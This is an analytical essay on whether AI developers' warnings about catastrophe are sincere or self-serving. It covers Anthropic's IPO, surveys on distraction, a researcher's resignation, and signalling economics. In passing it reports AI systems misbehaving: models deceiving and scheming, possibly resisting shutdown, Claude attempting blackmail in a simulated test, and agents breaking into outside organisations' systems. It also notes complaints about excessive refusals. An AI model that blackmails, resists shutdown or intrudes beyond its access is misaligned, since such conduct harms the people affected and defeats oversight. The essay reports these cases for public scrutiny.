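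Anthropic's listing plans cannot be the only reason for the warnings. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent in September 2025, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported, about three months before the first reports of those plans, and he had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. Fundraising in general is harder to rule out. Anthropic has always depended on investors, so nobody can check whether it warns less when it doesn't need money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

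Timing is also a poor test because the same technical advance can lead both an honest company and a cynical one to list shares and issue warnings in the same months. If a company's models suddenly become much better at writing software, its revenue jumps, which makes it a good time to sell shares. The same ability makes the models better at hacking and at building other models, which gives its safety staff more to worry about. The September warnings also followed the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, neither of which suited the company's sales campaign. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic defending its safety record after Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

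Comparing what a company tells different audiences is more informative. Anthropic did not play down catastrophe to investors, which would suggest that its warnings to legislators were insincere. In the public version of its S-1, released on 26 October, it states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also told investors that models might resist being shut down and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

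This consistency is only modest evidence of sincerity. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have a legal reason to do so, since investors can sue over an important omission. Still, Anthropic's 93 pages of risks are a lot. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, listed its risks in 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders' letter to shareholders also makes AI's dangers a reason to invest, by presenting Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world avoid them.

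### What the warnings cost

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* concluded in March that talk of AI's dangers works for fundraising but is "a scary pitch to consumers". Several chief executives privately told Axios reporters that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought the warnings were partly fundraising and partly ego, while Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said they might be honest.

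Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The possible consequences included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Anthropic said it expected to continue its advocacy anyway. In another passage, it named public backlash as a risk, but there it meant the reaction to a serious accident with any company's AI, not to its own advocacy.

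Anthropic had already incurred some of these costs. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company might suffer "material revenue losses" from the Pentagon's blacklisting and from the president's order, also in February, that federal agencies stop using its models. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, so the larger danger is that private customers leave too. However, a company could have had that dispute over military work without mentioning extinction. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also judged that most of Anthropic's quarrels with Washington had improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire.

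Safeguards can cost a company more than warnings do, because a model that refuses a request disappoints a paying customer. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that customers had complained about how often Anthropic's newest models refused, and that the company was trying to relax some of the safeguards. A company may have good technical reasons to do that, since crude safeguards block harmless requests. But Anthropic was still yielding to customers on refusals in the same month that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

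None of this put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum ever for a stock-market debut. The price rose a further 17 per cent on the first day. That does not show that the warnings helped. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (Reuters, 2026) credits the company's growth to demand for Claude, especially Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value during the autumn after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares.

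The advertising charge is strongest where buyers cannot test the product. A programmer can find out within a day whether Claude Code is any good, but an investor has to judge models that do not exist yet. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing on the expectation that those models will be immensely capable, and warnings about them support the same expectation. This gives the company an incentive to exaggerate, though the incentive would be just as strong if the warnings were true.

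### Distraction from present harms

The distraction charge is older than the listings. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. The editorial called such talk fearmongering, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes it.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of gaining from a shift in attention from present harms to future ones. Kayser-Bril is the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that most industries facing regulation, such as tobacco, cast doubt on the evidence of harm, whereas AI executives talk up a much larger harm in the future. Before 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels who wrote about the risks of AI meant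 documented problems such as discrimination. Musk's call for a moratorium and the one-sentence statement on extinction then came while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of that statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. By Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

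He sensibly does not claim that the executives planned this together, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. His case is weaker when he infers that the warnings made European governments go easy on AI companies because the warnings came first. Those governments had other reasons, including the wish to have AI companies of their own, and he offers no evidence that fear of extinction changed anyone's vote. The Act still became law in 2024, with rules for AI used in hiring and lending as well as for the most powerful general-purpose models. He also cites executives who called for a moratorium and then ignored it as proof of duplicity, but neither Altman nor Amodei signed that letter. He wrote that the companies relied more on films such as The Terminator than on facts in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

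Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains more narrowly that some dangers, such as the military use of AI, are neglected. She told the Associated Press that changing the subject makes Silicon Valley more comfortable because it also moves the conversation away from surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres.

Her example fits the coverage of September better than it fits Anthropic's behaviour over the year. The company's public fight with the Pentagon, partly over autonomous weapons, drew attention to military AI. Amodei has also talked for years about job losses, one of the present harms that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, accuses the companies of neglecting. Data centres would support Shoker's argument better. Anthropic's S-1 lists local opposition to them and possible new regulatory charges as threats to its business,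 so the company would gain if the public thought about something else.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether frightening headlines have this effect on individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments from 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person read five headlines with short introductions on one of three subjects, which were extinction and loss of control, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

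Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how many points the extinction headlines changed each rating, compared with no headlines. The P value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

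| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
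| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, on most measures, no less worried about anything else. The exception was the impact rating in the second study, where the extinction headlines made immediate harms seem almost half a point less serious, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it. A calculation from that study's P value suggests that any fall was about 0.2 points at most, but the study had no British participants, so it was not an exact repetition. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press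 release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

These experiments tested readers, whereas Kayser-Bril and Shoker are mostly complaining about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, makes the same distinction and leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines in a survey also cannot reproduce years of coverage. Testing the institutional charge would require counting hearings, articles and research grants before and after the big warnings, and comparing those counts with what would have been expected without the warnings.

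Other research suggests another way the warnings could help the companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to sustained action, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a company that wanted to avoid regulation could benefit from talking about extinction, because it would sound responsible without rousing many voters. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to rouse voters, and the study measured how people respond to messages, not why executives choose theirs. But its findings fit Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint that the companies' talk dissipates political will.

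### Where the charges collide

Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings led Europe to regulate AI companies more lightly. David Sacks thinks they are meant to make Washington regulate everyone more strictly except the companies that issue them. The same warning can hardly be a trick both to avoid regulation and to obtain it, unless the two men have different regulations in mind.

A company could be guilty of both gatekeeping and distraction if it supported tests for catastrophic risks, which it can afford and its smaller rivals perhaps cannot, while hoping that lawmakers leave data centres, surveillance and discrimination alone. Proving this would take evidence that the company had lobbied against rules on present harms, or had supported one kind of rule in exchange for relief from the other. Kayser-Bril and Sacks provide neither. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre,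 comes closer to providing evidence. He told the Associated Press that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that centre and are instead promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. That is a fair description of the embedded evaluators, but it leaves out Amodei's request for mandatory testing and for government power to block a model.

The charges of advertising and gatekeeping are easier to reconcile. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook thinks that the leading companies can use their reputation for safety to become the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers, which would starve smaller competitors of money and computing power without any new law. Exempting startups from regulation would not prevent this. But investors are also paying for rapid growth, and Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* notes that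 stock analysts might call a cautious Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a better model first.

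## The case for taking the warnings seriously

People who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about the companies that warn of it. Amodei, Altman and their colleagues think careful developers should keep building AI under binding rules. Some of the companies' current and former employees, and some outside campaigners, think the companies are unfit to manage the danger. These critics are relevant to the dispute over motives because most of the campaigners have no AI model to sell, yet consider the companies' warnings, if anything, too mild.

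### The developers' defence

Developers see their models months before the public does. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he could feel "the clock ticking down" after five years at Anthropic and with a view of the models coming in the next few months. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that within one or two years a generation of models might build the next one by itself. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In his view, public opinion swings between declaring that AI has hit a wall and announcing a breakthrough, while the models' measured abilities rise steadily.

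Amodei is more cautious about predicting catastrophe than the label "doomer" suggests. He rejects the theory that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power, and says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such neat theories turn out wrong. His own, simpler argument is that developers have already seen models deceive, scheme and cheat, and cannot reliably predict which strange behaviours training will produce. Some of these behaviours will persist, some of those will be destructive, and a more capable model can do more damage with them. He also makes a concession that would be unusual in an advertisement, that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and the sceptics may be right.

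Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. Anthropic's need for money therefore cannot have created his interest in safety. But the paper's main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, so it is weaker evidence that he had the same fears then as he does now.

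The warnings may also make Anthropic's business harder. Amodei predicts job losses from AI, though in his June essay he denied doing so to be a "prophet of doom". He also described hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for people's economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, his predictions increase opposition to the data centres his company needs.

The June essay also described the tests he wants the law to require. They would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. Anthropic is one of the few companies that train models that large, so it would face the tests from the first day. The tests of automated research would apply to its own work, since it uses Claude to help build the next Claude. Even so, the law could hurt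 other companies more than Anthropic.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the company had been discussing pacing AI development for weeks, as a main subject, and would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's emphasis had changed quickly, since in late July it had said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported.

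Amodei argues that people who fear AI have reason to keep building it, because others, including authoritarian states, would build it anyway. He also thinks a successful company can raise everyone's standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, as his critics complain.

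### Judging a claim apart from its source

Rejecting a claim because of its source is a mistake that logicians call the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to open may want to sell you a new lock, but if he opens the door with a hairpin while you watch, his motive no longer matters. People can also check some of Amodei's claims for themselves. Hugging Face and METR each examined the July attack, so nobody has to take his word that OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

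Suppose the locksmith says instead that burglars have a new tool, which he has seen but cannot show you. His motive makes the story weaker evidence, because he might have told it even if there were no tool, but it does not make the tool less likely to exist. Amodei's statements about unreleased models, and about what a swarm of agents could do in 6 to 12 months, are closer to this case.

Readers can also set aside a developer's motives and examine the proposal. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value because a reader can find flaws in the plan without rejecting the message. But someone who wants to know whether a danger that outsiders can't see is real will do better to ask other AI experts, preferably some with no AI products to sell.

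### The employees' statement

More than a thousand people inside the industry have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July request for tools to slow automated AI research. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a count from that evening that used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The count is little guide to what everyone else thinks, since people may not sign because they disagree, are cautious or never saw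 the text.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the new tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, was far more alarmed. He wrote in a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that he feared safety work would fall behind, and he thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

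Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the statement was too gentle. MIRI is a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. According to thezvi, Soares compared the signatories to engineers who praise how a bridge could improve commutes when experts disagree only about how likely it is to collapse. But the careful wording attracted people who would never have signed Soares's version. Amodei signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who publicly condemned Amodei's company six weeks later.

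### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the first post reached 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI.

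The researcher who quit Anthropic made a narrower criticism than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but not fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he suggested coordination between companies and, if necessary, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He disclosed no hidden wrongdoing, though people call him a whistleblower. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

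Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If this is true, developers have been understating their fears in public, not exaggerating them as advertising. But Coxon named nobody, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him the next day. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal guess, and nobody knows how to calculate the true figure. The admission is better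 evidence, because it concerns his own field, reflects badly on his employer's progress and came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he published his pacing plan four days after the resignation. The blogger paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. That is nearly right, except that Amodei thinks Anthropic can hold back under pressure when it matters, while Coxon expects it to give way.

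### The campaigners' case against the companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, shares Coxon's expectation. He complains that once the public is alarmed, the companies' talk dissipates and redirects political will that somebody could be using to do good. But he does not object to every statement from inside the industry. In July, according to thezvi, the employees' request made him substantially more hopeful that the world would choose wisely.

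Later events lend this some support. By Amodei's account, the White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Public alarm therefore reached the government, but the resulting accord resembled the companies' own proposal. The companies may simply have had the most practical idea. Still, Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

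Campaigners had made a similar objection in August, when dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter about AI cyberattacks. The companies warned of a "limited window" in which to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet, and asked governments to pay for cyber defence and give vulnerable institutions access to defensive AI. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight for the companies creating it.

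Branch's argument is hard to answer on its own terms, particularly as some signatories could expect to sell the defensive AI. He is less fair when he accuses the whole industry of fighting regulation, because Anthropic had asked for binding tests two months earlier. He also said it was hard to take the companies seriously when they had created the problem, but people who make a dangerous product often know best how dangerous it is. Having made it does give them a poor claim to decide how everyone else should be protected, which is Branch's main point.

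Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode AI, has made a more detailed case against Anthropic, which appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the commentator thezvi. Calvin says the company dropped from its safety policy a promise to slow down or stop, even alone, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of expensive decisions, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that these were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Thezvi also reports that in November Amodei came out against broad federal override of state law.

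Another item on Calvin's list concerns cybersecurity tests in which three versions of Claude broke into the systems of three outside organisations, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew. A company that advertised its models by making them sound dangerous would be unlikely to play down such incidents. The letter fits better with Gary Marcus's suspicion that the companies are advertising their caution, and better still with the campaigners' view that no company should judge its own accidents.

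### How independent are the insiders?

Employees often receive part of their pay in shares, so they profit if warnings make their company look more valuable. The signatories' holdings are not public, but Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest, though he attacked OpenAI as well. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats a claim, based partly on a photograph from a conference, that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. He would have given up his Anthropic shares in either case.

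Coxon's critics are more interested in who helped him, and some of that help is on the record. Kokotajlo says he advised Coxon before the resignation. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the post. Townhall lists Kokotajlo, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network among those who reposted it within 15 minutes. Calvin's organisation also helped organise the employees' statement, so several of the insiders' appeals passed through the same small circle of campaigners. However, Calvin's list makes it very unlikely that this circle is a front for Anthropic.

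Other claims depend on a single report. In late September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. It cited two unnamed people and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That same day Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all." According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he also told the Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it. The firm sent the email the day after the post, so it conflicts with the first denial but not necessarily with the second. RedState adds that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement,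 which would mean the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Coxon and the firm did not answer Pirate Wires' questions.

Townhall also reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns to regulate AI and has invested in Anthropic. The scholarship came four years before the resignation, so it is poor evidence that anyone paid for the warning. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, presents Coxon's publicity as part of a network of donors and advocates whose work benefits Anthropic. He shows that some of these people share donors and beliefs, but gives no evidence of a payment or instruction connected with the resignation.

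The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more plausible allegation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says that Coxon feared AI before joining either company and chose his timing with help from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

In Coxon's defence, Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if a fake grassroots campaign could win 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. The industry has tried to improve its image. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to an industry-funded political committee, had marketing agencies offer influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's AI. Coxon may still have had professional help, because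 a firm can launch a message that millions of people then share without being paid. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (2026) notes that the Pirate Wires report does not establish that he fabricated his warnings.

If the report is accurate, Coxon misled a television audience, and listeners should trust him less on claims that only he can vouch for, including what executives say in private. His conduct would not affect what Hubinger and Amodei said in public under their own names. If Coxon already feared AI when he arrived, as Goertzel's account suggests, his resignation is weaker evidence that the work itself frightens people who begin with open minds.

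### Scientists outside the companies

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had already given versions of Coxon's warning. The most eminent of them are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that dozens of governments support. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and neither runs a company that sells frontier models. Bengio does have some connection to the circle that Wilcox describes, since the early donors to his nonprofit, LawZero, included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round.

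Hinton and Bengio's agreement counts for more if they drew on separate evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. One warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. A warning from a second expert who has made separate observations should raise it to 50 per cent, but if the second expert merely repeats the first, it should stay at 25 per cent. Hinton and Bengio fall between these two cases, because they bring their own judgement to evidence that many other people have also read.

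Much of the evidence behind the warnings comes from the developers. Wilcox, for example, attacks Anthropic by citing a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs, a result that Anthropic itself published. If the test was misleading, it could have misled Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's own staff. The scientists' agreement makes it much less likely that the fear is merely a sales technique, but it cannot rule out a shared error or confirm what Amodei says about models the scientists have never seen.

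Anyone who counts the eminent experts behind the warnings would also have to count those who disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has read much the same research and has long dismissed the fear of extinction. Another expert opinion on the same papers would therefore add little compared with new observations from people outside the developers' control, such as Hugging Face's discovery of the agents in its own systems.

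## How much a speaker's interest should count

A listener who knows that a speaker has a commercial motive still has to decide how much to discount the warning. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. They distinguish words, which an insincere speaker can say without losing anything, from acts that would lose such a speaker too much to be worth taking.

### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Listeners can still learn something from it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an adviser who knows more than the listener but wants a different response from the one the listener would choose with the same knowledge. They proved that such an adviser can credibly convey only rough information.

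Suppose a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, while the adviser always wants 10 points more. If the listener believed exact numbers, the adviser would add 10 to each, so the listener can't rely on them. But the adviser can still truthfully say whether the danger is above or below 30. The listener responds to "below" with precautions of 15 and to "above" with precautions of 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from both responses. The adviser prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie. If the adviser wants at least 25 points more than the listener does, the listener learns nothing.

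According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, and nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. AI executives are somewhere in between, since they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else but also profit if investors believe their models are extraordinarily powerful. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly is therefore best read as a claim that the danger is serious, with little weight given to the exact figure.

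### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can identify able workers when they cannot observe ability directly. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. The effort of taking a course of study is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able one. If employers pay 2 to people who have taken the course and 1 to everyone else, the course raises pay by 1, so only able workers find it worth taking. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

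The signal works only because it is easier for the able worker to send. Macmillan's *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about warranties. A company that makes reliable goods expects few claims, so it can offer a warranty more cheaply than a company that makes unreliable ones. An AI company that stops training for a month loses time and revenue whether it is sincere or not, but a sincere company also gets something it wants, a lower risk of catastrophe. The pause is therefore a smaller net loss to a sincere company, which is why pausing is evidence of sincerity.

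### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a danger is real. A sincere speaker has a 90 per cent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, because honest experts make mistakes in both directions. A strategic speaker always warns, because the speaker benefits from warning.

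If 300 of 1,000 such cases involve a real danger, a sincere speaker would warn in 270 of those 300 and in 70 of the 700 safe cases, so 270 of the 340 warnings, or 79 per cent, would be right. A strategic speaker would warn in all 1,000 cases, so 30 per cent of the warnings would be right. A listener who considers the two kinds of speaker equally likely should pool their warnings and put the chance of a real danger at 43 per cent (570 of 1,340).

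Suppose the speaker then does something expensive, such as halting a project. A sincere speaker does this as often as they warn. A strategic speaker does it only 20 per cent of the time, whether or not there is danger. If the two kinds of speaker are equally likely, seeing this raises the listener's belief that there is danger to 61 per cent.

| The listener thinks the speaker is | The speaker | In 300 dangerous cases | In 700 safe cases | Belief in the danger |
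|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely sincere | Warns | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Sincere or strategic, equally likely | Warns | 285 | 385 | 43% |
| Surely strategic | Warns | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Sincere or strategic, equally likely | Takes the costly act | 165 | 105 | 61% |

Even if the speaker is certain to be strategic, the warning leaves the listener's estimate of the danger at 30 per cent, where it began. As in the locksmith example, a motive to exaggerate does not make the danger less likely. The exception would be a company that warned more often when there was no danger, perhaps because it kept quiet about real dangers for fear that the government would shut it down.

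A warning should also make the listener more suspicious of the speaker. Strategic speakers always warn and sincere ones usually stay silent, so hearing a warning lowers the chance that the speaker is sincere from 50 to 25 per cent, even though it raises the chance that the danger is real. Seeing the costly act raises the chance of sincerity to 63 per cent. A reader could therefore reasonably finish Amodei's essays more worried about AI and less trusting of Amodei.

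### How people judge interested speakers

Psychologists have tested how knowing a speaker's interests affects whether listeners are persuaded. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview about the powers of the courts. Some read that the speaker was a convicted criminal and others that he was a respected official. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, he persuaded hardly anyone. When he argued for tougher courts, against his own interest, he was about as persuasive as the official making the same case.

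Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found a similar effect in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Participants read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. The researchers varied what participants knew about the candidate's background and audience. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected, for instance when the candidate was addressing supporters of business. In those cases, participants inferred that he had taken the position because the facts supported it.

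A manufacturer who says its product could kill people is ordinarily arguing against its own interest, and so should be very persuasive. AI developers are much less persuasive to listeners who believe, as Michael Burry does, that talk of danger makes the technology look valuable. Admissions of particular failures are harder to explain as advertising. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several, including Anthropic's announcement on 30 July that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, Google reported similar intrusions by its Gemini model, four months after they happened and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. A voluntary admission is better evidence of candour than one prompted by a reporter, though Anthropic's came nine days after OpenAI admitted to the attack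 on Hugging Face.

Eagly and her colleagues also distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but won't say it, while one with a knowledge bias has a distorted view of the truth. The public argument about AI companies is mostly about reporting bias, but knowledge bias can reduce a warning's value as evidence just as much. If a sincere speaker fears AI so much that he also warns in half the safe cases, his warning raises the listener's belief from 30 to only 44 per cent. A warning from someone who is as likely as not to be strategic raises it about as much. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so knowing that its employees are honest is not enough to judge how much their opinions are worth.

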